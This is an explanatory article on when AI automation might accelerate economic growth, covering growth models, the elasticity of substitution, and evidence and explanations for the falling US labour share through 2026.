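# When could AI automation make economic growth accelerate? The labour share, capital and the growth models

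## What counts as accelerating growth, and why has growth been steady?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly percentage change in gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, which economists customarily use to represent the richest economies, growth has averaged about 2% a year for a century and a half. The labour share, which is the part of the value of output that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, was also roughly constant for much of that time.

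Advances in artificial intelligence have led growth economists to ask whether both patterns could end. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth rates rise, though he expects the tasks that machines cannot yet do to delay this. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the formal models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that machines able to replace people throughout production would raise the growth rate dramatically and push the labour share towards zero.

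### Steady, faster and accelerating growth

Economic growth accelerates only if the growth rate itself keeps rising. Growth at a constant rate is called steady, or exponential, growth. For example, an economy that grows by 2% a year doubles its output about every 35 years. If a new technology raises the rate once, say to 4%, output doubles about every 18 years, and growth is steady at the new rate.

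The extreme case is explosive growth, which mathematicians call hyperbolic. Its simplest form is

dy/dt = y^(1+e), with e above zero,

where y is output and dy/dt is the speed at which output rises. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, y^e, so every increase in output also increases the rate of growth. With e at exactly zero the rate is constant and growth is steady.

The table shows four economies that all start with output of 100 and growth of 2%. Each cell gives that year's growth rate, then the level of output, with continuous compounding. The explosive economy has e = 1.

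| Path | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 2% | 2%; 100 | 2%; 149 | 2%; 223 | 2%; 266 |
| One step up to 4%, in year 10 | 2%; 100 | 4%; 182 | 4%; 406 | 4%; 581 |
| Rate rises by 0.1 point every year | 2%; 100 | 4%; 182 | 6%; 495 | 6.9%; 885 |
| Explosive | 2%; 100 | 3.3%; 167 | 10%; 500 | 100%; 5,000 |

At year 20 alone, the stepped and rising paths look identical, and the explosive path looks like the mildest of the three. But the explosive economy's output becomes infinite in year 50. Its first doubling takes 25 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

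No real economy can reach infinite output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a longer guide for readers outside economics, treat the infinity as a benchmark. They say growth might resemble such a path for some time, until land, energy or some other input runs short. Even in the model, infinite output can be centuries away. The number of years until then is one divided by the product of e and the starting annual growth rate, so an economy that starts at 2% with e = 0.1 would take 500 years.

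Papers differ in what they call explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek's guide uses "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without limit over time, and "Type II" for output that becomes infinite at a finite date. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses "explosive" for any growth faster than exponential, which covers the third and fourth rows of the table.

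### How output depends on machines and people

Growth models rest on a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, which covers anything that raises output without more capital or labour, mainly better technology. The exponent α lies between zero and one. A 1% rise in capital raises output by about α%, and a 1% rise in labour raises it by about (1−α)%. Doubling both inputs doubles output, because a second earth with the same people and machines would presumably produce as much as the first.

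Under competition, α is also capital's share of income. One extra machine adds αY/K to output. A firm that paid the machine's owner less than this would lose the machine to a rival, and no firm would pay more than the machine brings in. The rental price of a machine is therefore αY/K, and the owners of all K machines together receive αY. By the same reasoning, workers receive the rest of output, (1−α)Y. With α at one third, a common value in the models, workers receive two thirds. Real firms often have some market power, so in the statistics, the income left after wages includes profits and rents as well as the return on capital.

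The Cobb-Douglas function makes the strong assumption that the shares of income going to capital and labour stay the same however much capital the economy accumulates. To relax it, economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose the price of machines falls by 1% relative to wages. If firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by 2%, σ is 2; if they raise it by only 0.5%, σ is 0.5. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because no price cut on left shoes would lead anyone to buy them without right ones. Factory goods and handmade goods have a high elasticity, and when the Industrial Revolution made factory goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them. By contrast, food took up most of a household's budget when it was scarce, and its share shrank as it became abundant.

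Those two histories give the general rule. Inputs with σ above one are gross substitutes, and the input that becomes more plentiful takes a growing share of income. With σ below one they are gross complements: the plentiful input loses share, and the scarce one limits the total. The production function that allows for both is

Y = A · [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ,

and it turns into Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches one. The number a sets capital's share at the starting point.

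Take an economy with output of 1 and a labour share of two thirds, hold its technology and workforce constant, and multiply its capital.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the capital | Labour share at that point | Output with 1,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 95% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 67% | 10 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 39% | 126 |

At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 1.5, however much the country invests, because there is nobody to run the additional machines. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in capital only a little more than doubles it, so growth that relies on investment alone fades. At σ = 2, output becomes nearly proportional to capital as capital accumulates, because production then requires very little labour. Investment alone can then sustain growth if the country saves enough.

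Ten times the capital raises pay per worker in all three rows of the example. Pay roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and rises by 72% at σ = 2, where the labour share falls from 67% to 39%. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls. Extra capital leaves the wage unchanged only if machines and people are perfect substitutes, at least in a model with no third input such as land.

In the guide, Trammell and Korinek reported estimates of the elasticity, σ, well below one from a variety of places and periods. The September 2025 revision of their review is more cautious and puts it at no more than one. Both imply that the bottom row is hypothetical for now. But σ can change because it depends on what machines can do, and it may differ between an economy with few machines per worker and one with many.

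### Two regularities and one explanation

In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts" about growth, which *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) revisited. Output per worker and capital per worker both grow at sustained rates. The return on capital is stable, as are the ratio of capital to output and the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Growth rates differ considerably among fast-growing countries. Discussions of AI usually reduce the list to two facts, that growth in output per person and the labour share are both roughly constant over the long run.

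Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts US GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars. Growth averaged 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007. The Great Depression cut GDP per person by nearly a fifth in four years, yet by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak. Growth was only roughly constant, averaging 2.5% from 1950 to 1973 and 1.8% over the following two decades. The labour share was quite stable from 1948 to 2000 and has fallen since.

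The explanation for why these two regularities occur together starts from the fact that an economy can turn its own output into capital but not into workers. It can set aside some of this year's steel and software for next year's factories. If technology stood still, capital would therefore grow faster than the workforce, as in the table above. With σ below one, growth would eventually stop while the labour share rose towards 100%. At σ = 1, the labour share would stay constant but growth would still eventually stop, and neither outcome occurred in the industrial era.

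Labour-augmenting technology, which lets each worker do more, reconciles the theory with the record. Trammell and Korinek put its pace in the developed world at around 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, one worker can do the work that two did 35 years earlier. The economy then behaves as if its workforce were growing by 2% a year, and capital can grow in step with that effective workforce.

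Capital tends to grow at the same rate as effective labour because the same saving rate adds proportionally less to capital when the stock is larger relative to output. In Jones's American data, the whole capital stock, including housing and public works, equals about three years of output. If the country adds 6% of each year's output to that stock, after replacing what wears out, capital grows by 6 divided by 3, or 2% a year, the same rate as effective labour. If capital were four years of output, the same saving would increase it by only 1.5% a year, more slowly than effective labour. At two years of output, capital would grow by 3%. The economy therefore moves back to the ratio of capital to output at which output, capital and effective labour all grow at the same rate. The ratio of capital to effective labour is then constant, and so are the shares of income. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in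 1961 that steady growth of this kind requires technology to act as though it multiplied labour. The A in the Cobb-Douglas function meets this condition because, with α at one third, growth in A of 1.33% a year has the same effect as labour-augmenting progress of 2%.

Trammell and Korinek point to Daron Acemoglu's argument that technology took the required form mostly because of profit incentives rather than luck. Investment cannot multiply labour, so labour becomes the bottleneck, and inventions that relieve it earn the most.

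Growth accounting confirms that capital deepening has contributed little. Jones splits the growth of output per hour in American private business, which averaged 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. Labour-augmenting productivity contributed 2.0 points, changes in the workforce such as longer schooling 0.3, and a rising ratio of capital to output 0.1. Under this method, investment that firms could afford only because technology had already raised output counts as part of technology's contribution. A more traditional split would attribute more of the growth to capital. The productivity figure is also a residual, so it includes much besides invention. For example, it includes the better use of talent across occupations, to which Jones and three co-authors attribute 15 to 20% of growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2008. Over that period, the share of American doctors and lawyers who were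 white men fell from 94% to 62%.

Technical progress can look "labour-augmenting" in the totals for the whole economy even if inventors have mostly improved machines rather than workers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary study, finds that within single tasks in the American economy the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. It also finds that the gain from automation comes mainly from handing tasks to machines that improve quickly. Trammell and Korinek's review explains how this can happen. Suppose production takes a hundred tasks, none of which can easily stand in for another, and people perform fifty of them. If machines take over twenty-five of those, the same workforce can put twice as much effort into each of the remaining twenty-five. In the totals for the whole economy, this looks like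 workers becoming more productive. Partial automation of this kind has gone on for two centuries alongside steady growth.

### When growth did speed up

Steady growth is a recent condition. Jones tabulates Angus Maddison's historical estimates for Western Europe and the United States combined:

| Period | Growth of GDP per person, per year | Growth of population, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–1000 | −0.03% | 0.01% |
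| 1000–1500 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24% | 1.01% |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94% | 0.76% |

Figures for the distant past are rough, and income seems to have slipped during the first millennium, but the overall trend is hard to dispute. It goes back further for population, which Michael Kremer estimates grew by 0.00035% a year from 1,000,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE.

The leading explanation is a loop between people and ideas, which Ronald Lee and Kremer modelled and Jones and Romer restate. It depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Two carpenters cannot do this with a tape measure, but every carpenter can use the fact that a triangle with sides of three, four and five has a right angle. A larger population finds more ideas, and everyone benefits from each of them.

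In the model, farmers work a fixed amount of land, and each person comes up with a certain number of ideas a year in the course of other work. When income rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people at the same standard of living. If land has an exponent of one third in the production function and labour two thirds, income per person is proportional to A, the stock of ideas, divided by the cube root of the population. Income therefore stays at subsistence only if the population grows with the cube of A. If the stock of ideas doubles, the land supports eight times as many people, who produce new ideas eight times as fast. Because the stock is twice as large, its growth rate is four times as high. This is the explosive equation with e = 2, and any exponent on land below one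 gives some positive e.

Jones and Romer cite a natural experiment in support. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off five regions from one another, and by about 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology. Eurasia and Africa had ocean-going ships, the Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had polished stone tools, and Tasmania had less. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, the people had died out. But five cases are few, and the regions differed in more than size. Jones himself concedes a weakness in the model's other half, which is that until recently people who needed more land could often move and find it. In that case, population pressure on a fixed stock of land was not what held incomes down. Other economists explain the escape from stagnation by the accumulation of skills or by the shift from farming to manufacturing.

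If the loop was the cause, it broke at the step from income to population. Well before population growth reached the biological limit on fertility, families in richer countries chose to have fewer children. In the table, population growth in the West falls after 1900 while income growth keeps rising. World population growth slowed later. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts it at 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1800 and 1.9% between 1950 and 1975, followed by the first slowdown, to 1.6%.

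Higher output still pays for more machines, but it no longer leads to more people who could come up with new ideas. Technology has kept advancing partly because countries have moved a growing share of their people into research, which has offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. That share cannot rise forever, and Jones and Romer note that nearly all demographic projections show the world's population peaking this century. They think that forces such as better education and many more Chinese and Indian researchers could offset this, but the stock of ideas will probably have to grow without a growing human population.

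An economy that produces more can build more machines within months or years, whereas the supply of workers depends on people's decisions to have children. Until now, the ability to add machines quickly has mattered less than it might have, because machines needed people to work alongside them. What happens to growth if machines do the work that people did?

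## How far has workers' share of income fallen?

If machines were taking over much of the economy's work and could easily replace people, workers' share of income would fall. In the United States that share has been falling for about 25 years, and in 2026 it reached the lowest level on record. The size of the fall depends on whose earnings count as pay, what counts as output, and which year the comparison starts.

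Most news reports take their figure for the labour share from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947. It covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing, and made up about 76% of GDP in 2025. The sector's labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

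*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) dates the peak to the last quarter of 1960. The table's averages come from *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026), its typical ranges from the blog Conversable Economist (2017), and its figure for early 2000 from the newsletter Popular Information.

| Period | Labour share, US nonfarm business |
|---|---|
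| 1950s to early 1970s | typically 63–65% |
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (peak) | 66.2% |
| 1980s | 62.4% on average |
| 1990s | 61.7% on average |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2009 to early 2017 | typically 56–58% |
| 2020 to early 2026 | 55.5% on average |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The labour share has fallen by 13.2 percentage points since its 1960 peak and by 10.9 points since early 2000. Both comparisons start at an unusually high quarter and end at the latest one, which is the lowest in the data, so they make the fall look as large as possible. The average since 2020 is 6.2 points below the 1990s average, which is a fairer measure of the change in level.

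Most of the fall came after 2000. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the average share slipped by only 0.7 points. The share then dropped during the 2000s, settled for several years after the 2009 recession, and fell sharply again after the pandemic. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that this latest drop resembles the earlier ones in its relation to the business cycle. But econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that before 2000 the share tended to rise when unemployment was low, because workers could bargain for more. This time it has kept falling while unemployment stayed low.

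### Why 53.0% was a record low after 52.8%

On 6 August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated the labour share at 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026. A month later it lowered this to 52.8%, after reducing its estimate of hourly pay. On 5 November it announced 53.0% for the third quarter and called that the lowest level in the series, although both of its earlier figures for the second quarter were lower.

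This is because the second-quarter figure had been revised up in the meantime. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes most of its data on output and pay from the national accounts, and the annual update of those accounts on 30 September 2026 revised both as far back as 2021. The Bureau now estimates that hourly pay in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 5.1% in the first quarter, up from an earlier estimate of 2.1%, and 4.0% in the second, up from 2.6%. Output was also revised up, but by less. In the business sector, which is nonfarm business plus farms, the new data raised second-quarter pay per hour by 1.2% and the value of output per hour by about 0.4%.

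On the revised data, the labour share fell between the second and third quarters. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists an index version of the series at 94.362 for the second quarter and 93.729 for the third. If 93.729 corresponds to 53.0%, then 94.362 corresponds to about 53.4%.

| Quarter | Figures published before November 2026 | On the November data |
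|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 53.8% (January) | about 53.9% |
| First, 2026 | 54.1% (May), 53.7% (by August) | about 54.0% |
| Second, 2026 | 52.9% (August), 52.8% (September) | about 53.4% |
| Third, 2026 | – | 53.0% |

In January 2026, the Bureau published a figure of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, a record low (Fortune, 2026). In May it published a higher figure, 54.1%, and called that the record low too. It had revised the January figure in between, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. Changes of half a point between releases therefore mean little, but revisions of this size are far too small to explain a fall of six or ten points.

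The third-quarter figure may also change when the Bureau publishes its revised release, scheduled for 8 December 2026. The Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of that quarter's annualised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% and cut its estimate of GDP price growth from 2.3% to 1.9%, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft überrascht*. Together these changes raise the quarter's output in current dollars by about 0.1%. If pay estimates stayed the same, that would lower the labour share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. New pay data could move it further in either direction.

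### What the figure counts

The numerator of the labour share is the pay of employees, including employers' contributions to benefits and payroll taxes, plus an estimate of what the self-employed earn by their work. The denominator is the money value of the sector's output. Dividing both by hours worked gives a more useful form:

labour share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output).

The labour share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of an hour's output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay rose by 4.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.1% and the price of output by 4.1%. The value of an hour's output therefore rose by about 6%, so the labour share fell by 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point. Consumer prices rose by less than either pay or the price of business output, so hourly pay still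 bought 1.0% more than a year earlier.

The labour share also treats all employees as one group, so a chief executive's salary counts in the same way as a cleaner's. As econjared notes, the share could rise because the highest earners were doing better while low earners fell behind. It measures how income divides between work and ownership, and a separate measure is needed to show how pay divides among workers.

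### People who own the business they work in

A self-employed plumber earns one income, partly from her work and partly from her van, tools and customer list. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that she has no reason to separate the two in her records, so it assumes that her work earns the same per hour as that of employees in her sector. If those employees earn $40 an hour and she works 2,000 hours a year, the Bureau counts $80,000 as her labour income. If her business makes $100,000, the other $20,000 counts as capital income. But if it makes only $60,000, her capital income is recorded as minus $20,000, and the measured labour share is higher than the true share could be.

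Errors of this kind affect the trend only if their size changes. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded that it did. According to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*, they attributed a third of the apparent fall to the Bureau's method for the self-employed. After their correction, the average share was still a little over 4 percentage points lower in 2010–12 than in 1948–87. Michael Giandrea and Shawn Sprague, two economists at the Bureau, have published evidence against the correction, so the one-third estimate is disputed.

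That dispute concerns the years up to 2012, and the share has fallen further since. Data on corporations provide a check on the recent fall, because corporations have no self-employed proprietors whose pay needs estimating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in September that labour costs per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 0.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while profits per unit rose by 17.8%. Those figures predate the annual update, but the gap is too wide for the update to have closed it.

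The tax code creates a different problem in corporate data. An ordinary American corporation pays tax on its profits. "Pass-through" businesses, such as partnerships and S-corporations, pass their profits to the owners, who pay personal income tax on them. Changes to the tax code over several decades made the pass-through form more attractive. The owner of a medical practice organised this way can take less of her earnings as salary and more as profit. She does the same work, but the statistics record a fall in labour income and a rise in capital income.

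Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who studied this shift earlier with Matthew Smith and Danny Yagan, attribute about a third of the fall in the labour share to it, econjared reports. Most of the missing labour income is in professional services, finance and health care, where owners and workers are often the same people. Counting pass-through owners' profits as pay would raise the labour share, but about two thirds of the fall would remain. It wouldn't raise anyone's income, and little of the added pay would belong to ordinary employees, since pass-through owners are mostly at the top of the income distribution.

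The corrections for the self-employed and for pass-through owners each remove about a third of the fall in the labour share, but they apply to different measures, so they can't be added to conclude that only a third of the fall is real. Elsby and his co-authors corrected the Bureau's headline series up to 2012. Zidar and Zwick's chart shows the corporate labour share, which includes no imputed pay for proprietors, and its sharp drop comes after 2000.

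### Software, research and depreciation

The national accounts used to treat a firm's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and they revised earlier years to match. This lowers the measured labour share. Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100 and pays its staff 65, including 5 for programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Under the old treatment, output is 100 and the labour share is 65%. Under the new one, the software counts as a product worth 5, so output is 105. Pay is still 65, so the labour share is 62%.

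This effect grows as firms spend more on software and research. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that it accounts for the entire long-run decline of the American labour share. They found no downward trend in the share when they treated software, research and artistic works as running costs throughout.

This is the most radical correction, and what it proves is debatable. Software that a firm uses for five years is an investment in the same sense as a lathe, so the new treatment describes the economy better. On that view, Koh and his co-authors have identified which kind of capital gained, and the fall itself is real. The official figures have a narrower weakness, which is that they count all of the additional income as going to the firm's owners, although some of it may go to the people who wrote the software or did the research, for example through shares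 in the company.

Software also becomes obsolete quickly, which raises the question of whether to count depreciation as income. Depreciation is the part of each year's output that goes to replacing worn-out or outdated equipment, so neither workers nor owners can spend it. The Bureau's series is a gross measure, which includes depreciation in the denominator, while a net measure excludes it.

Labour's gross and net shares of income can move in opposite directions. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, reports that labour's net share of corporate income rose modestly between 1947 and 2000 because depreciation took up a growing part of gross output. Economists generally attribute that growth in depreciation to computers and other short-lived equipment. After 2000 the net share fell too. The Richmond Fed concludes that neither depreciation nor the treatment of the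 self-employed can explain the fall of the past two decades.

In the national accounts, the pay of employees across the whole economy fell from 58.4% of gross domestic income in 1970 to 51.9% in 2024, a drop of 6.5 percentage points. Depreciation rose from 12.8% to 16.5% of gross domestic income over the same period. After subtracting depreciation from income, employees' share fell from 67.0% to 62.2%, a drop of 4.8 points, or about three quarters of the gross fall.

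The Tax Foundation, a policy think tank, also removes taxes such as sales tax and tariffs, which customers pay but which are income to neither workers nor owners. In the second quarter of 2026, about $23.7 trillion of private-sector income was left after both deductions. The Tax Foundation calculates that employee pay, as a share of this total, has returned to around its 1947 level and is within its historical range.

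This finding is consistent with the Richmond Fed's, because a net share that rose until 2000 and then fell can end up within its old range and still be well below its peak. The starting year also matters because employee pay leaves out the self-employed, who were a larger part of the workforce in the 1940s, when many more Americans had their own farms and shops. Their earnings were also mostly a reward for work, so employee pay alone understates how much labour received at the beginning of the period.

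### Housing and the whole economy

Housing affects any measure of the labour share for the whole economy. The national accounts treat a family that owns its home as a landlord renting to itself, and they count the imputed rent as output. Almost none of this rent goes to workers. When housing becomes more expensive, output in money terms rises and the labour share falls, even if every firm divides its income between workers and owners as before.

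Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that the whole increase in the net capital share in the large rich economies since 1948 came from housing. In the rest of the economy, capital's net share fell until the 1970s and then recovered, with no overall gain. His finding is a serious objection to the claim that owners of machines and businesses had been taking a growing share of income since the war. The objection is weaker against the Bureau's series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes, and his data end before the latest drop.

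For the whole American economy, Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal* calculated that workers received 51% of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet. Corporate profits took 12.1%, the highest share since 1950. Ip's figure is a few points below the Bureau's because it counts none of the self-employed's income as wages and includes housing. Including government partly offsets this, since the accounts value most public services by what the staff cost. Both measures have fallen to record lows, Ip's by about 7 points since 1970 and the Bureau's by 10 or more from its typical level in the early 1970s.

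### Other countries

In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman drew attention to the fall in the labour share across many countries. They collected data for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012 and focused on corporations, to avoid having to split self-employed people's income between labour and capital. The labour share had fallen in 42 of the countries, and the global corporate labour share had fallen by about 5 percentage points.

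Later work suggests that the international decline was weaker than it first appeared. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton noted in 2020 that corporate data in many countries outside the United States include a good deal of housing. After they removed the housing and treated the self-employed consistently, the labour share was roughly stable in the main European economies, while the American share still fell. Britain is a common example of a large economy with no clear decline since the 1990s.

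The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, publishes a worldwide estimate that includes the labour income of the self-employed. In May 2025 it estimated that workers received 52.4% of global GDP in 2024, down from 53.0% in 2014. That fall of 0.6 percentage points is small compared with the American one. The estimates for many poorer countries are rough because so many people there work for themselves. The global figures are also not comparable in level with the Bureau's 53.0%, which covers only part of the American economy.

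### How much of the fall is agreed

Economists broadly agree that the American labour share, as the official statistics measure it, has fallen substantially since about 2000. In the business sector, the average since 2020 is plausibly 4 to 6 percentage points below the average of the 1990s. The upper end is the unadjusted difference of 6.2 points. The lower end assumes that about a third of that difference is owners' pay recorded as profit, a fraction based loosely on Zidar and Zwick's estimate for corporations. The latest quarters are about 2.5 points below the average since 2020, and nobody yet knows whether the share will stay that low. Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist quoted by Phillips, finds that the return on capital at nonfinancial corporations also moved to a higher level after the pandemic.

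There is much less agreement about the longer record. Workers' share of gross income has fallen 13 percentage points since 1960. But employees' share net of depreciation and taxes is within its postwar range, and the long-run decline disappears if software and research are treated as running costs. A net measure is better for studying who can spend the economy's income. Depreciation should be included when the question is whether production relies more on machines and software and less on people, because a firm that replaces its servers every four years is paying for capital, as is a firm that pays its shareholders.

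## Why has workers' share fallen, and is AI part of it?

Workers' share of income can fall because machines take over part of the work, or because firms raise their prices further above their costs and keep the difference. The official labour share can drop by the same amount either way. But only automation increases how much output an economy gains by adding machines, and the growth models depend on that quantity.

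### Returns to machines and pure profits

Pure profit is what a firm has left after paying its workers and suppliers and giving investors the return they require on its machines and buildings. Strong competition keeps it near zero, because a rival can undercut any firm that earns it. A firm with market power can hold its price above the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call the ratio of price to this cost the mark-up.

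The table shows an economy with an income of 100 and no pure profit at the start. In the second row, machines take over some tasks. In the third, production methods stay the same but firms set their prices 11% above cost.

| | Wages | Return on machines | Pure profit | Labour's share of income | Labour's share of costs | Extra output from 1% more machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.40% |
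| Automation | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54% | 54% | 0.46% |
| Market power | 54 | 36 | 10 | 54% | 60% | 0.40% |

The exponent α in the production function is capital's share of costs. It equals one minus the labour share only if pure profits are zero. An economist who calculated α as one minus the labour share in the bottom row would get 0.46 and overestimate how much adding machines could raise output.

No statistical agency records pure profit. Company profits in the national accounts include the ordinary return on equipment that shareholders have paid for, and the rest of non-labour income includes depreciation and sales taxes. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, estimate that capital receives only 17 to 24% of gross income. Researchers therefore have to infer how much income goes to machines, and explanations for the falling labour share differ on the amount.

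### Cheaper capital goods

In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman documented the fall across 59 countries and attributed much of it to cheaper investment goods. Advances in computing had cut the price of these goods by about 25% relative to consumer goods since the 1970s, and firms responded by using more capital and less labour. Cheaper investment goods raise capital's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is above one.

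Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ by comparing countries. The labour share had fallen further where investment goods had become cheaper faster, and the strength of that link implied a σ of about 1.25. At that value, a 25% drop in the cost of using capital multiplies capital's share by 0.75^(−0.25), or 1.075. A capital share of one third would rise to 35.8%, so labour's share would fall by 2.5 percentage points. That is half of the 5-point fall in the global corporate labour share, and their full model also explained about half of it.

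The result reverses if σ is below one, and Trammell and Korinek's review puts σ at no more than one. If σ is 0.8, the same drop in price would raise the labour share by nearly 2 points. The American timing also fits this explanation poorly, because computer prices fell especially fast in the late 1990s, when the labour share was rising.

### Automation against new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute the fall to changes in which tasks machines perform, regardless of the price of machines. When a machine takes over a task such as welding a seam or checking an invoice, firms no longer need people for it, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Cheaper production also lets firms expand and hire for their remaining tasks, which can raise wages but doesn't restore labour's share. New tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming after computers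 arrived, can restore it.

A 2019 study of American industries examined changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain. It counted the unexplained falls as displacement and the rises as new tasks.

| Period | Displacement, effect on labour demand per year | New tasks, effect per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

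A net loss of 0.35% a year adds up to about 10% over three decades, enough to reduce a labour share of 63% to about 57%. On these figures, about two thirds of the deterioration after 1987 came from faster displacement and one third from the slower arrival of new tasks.

Because the method works by elimination, it would count a fall in an industry's labour share as displacement even if the cause was higher mark-ups or the loss of a union. Direct measures of automation give smaller effects. In a separate study of local labour markets, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports. Together, these effects reduce total pay by less than 1%, and American firms added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Software may have displaced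 more work, but it is harder to count.

Automation can lower labour's share and still raise pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In their model, when a country has plenty of capital per worker, further automation raises output by more than it reduces labour's share.

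### Large firms with small payrolls

An industry's labour share can fall even if the labour share within each firm stays the same. Suppose one retailer pays 70% of the value it adds in wages and a rival pays 50%. If they are the same size, the industry's labour share is 60%, and it falls to 55% if the rival grows to three quarters of the market.

Using census records of American firms from 1982 to 2012, David Autor and four co-authors found that most of the fall in labour's share came from sales shifting towards "superstar" firms with low labour shares. The fall was larger in industries where sales became more concentrated. In retail, the four largest firms in a typical industry increased their share of sales from about 15% to 30%. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that the overall labour share in manufacturing fell from 62% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, even though the typical factory's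 labour share rose by 3 percentage points.

These studies show where the fall happened, but not why. A large retailer may have a low labour share because it has automated its warehouses, or because its customers have few alternatives. Autor and his co-authors did not estimate how much of the shift automation caused.

### Mark-ups and pure profits

Simcha Barkai tried to measure the pure profit of American nonfinancial corporations between 1984 and 2014. He multiplied the value of their capital by the return investors would require, which he based on bond yields, depreciation and expected changes in the price of capital goods. He counted the income left after wages and this payment as pure profit. Interest rates fell so far that the required payments to capital shrank as a share of output, as wages did. Pure profit's share rose by more than 12 percentage points, which is more than labour's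 share fell, so on this account none of the income workers lost went to pay for machines.

Barkai's result depends heavily on the required return. If investors in risky companies still expected high returns while bond yields fell, part of what Barkai counts as pure profit is an ordinary return on capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman later showed that this kind of calculation also produces large profits in the 1960s and 1970s, when the labour share was high. That is hard to reconcile with a long rise in market power.

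Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated mark-ups from the accounts of listed American companies, by comparing sales with the cost of inputs that firms can adjust quickly. The average mark-up, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Firms that already had high mark-ups accounted for most of the increase.

That estimate is too large if applied to the whole economy. When firms have market power, the labour share equals (1−α) divided by the mark-up. If α is one third, an increase in the mark-up from 1.21 to 1.61 cuts the labour share from 55% to 41%, a bigger fall than the official statistics show. James Traina found that most of the increase in the mark-up disappears if marketing and management count as adjustable costs.

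### Trade and bargaining power

Firms can also replace domestic workers with imports. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that payroll shares fell most in the American industries whose exposure to imports grew most. This relationship could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the payroll share fell over about 25 years. But the labour share also fell in retail and wholesale trade, which face little foreign competition, and in China, which took on much of the work.

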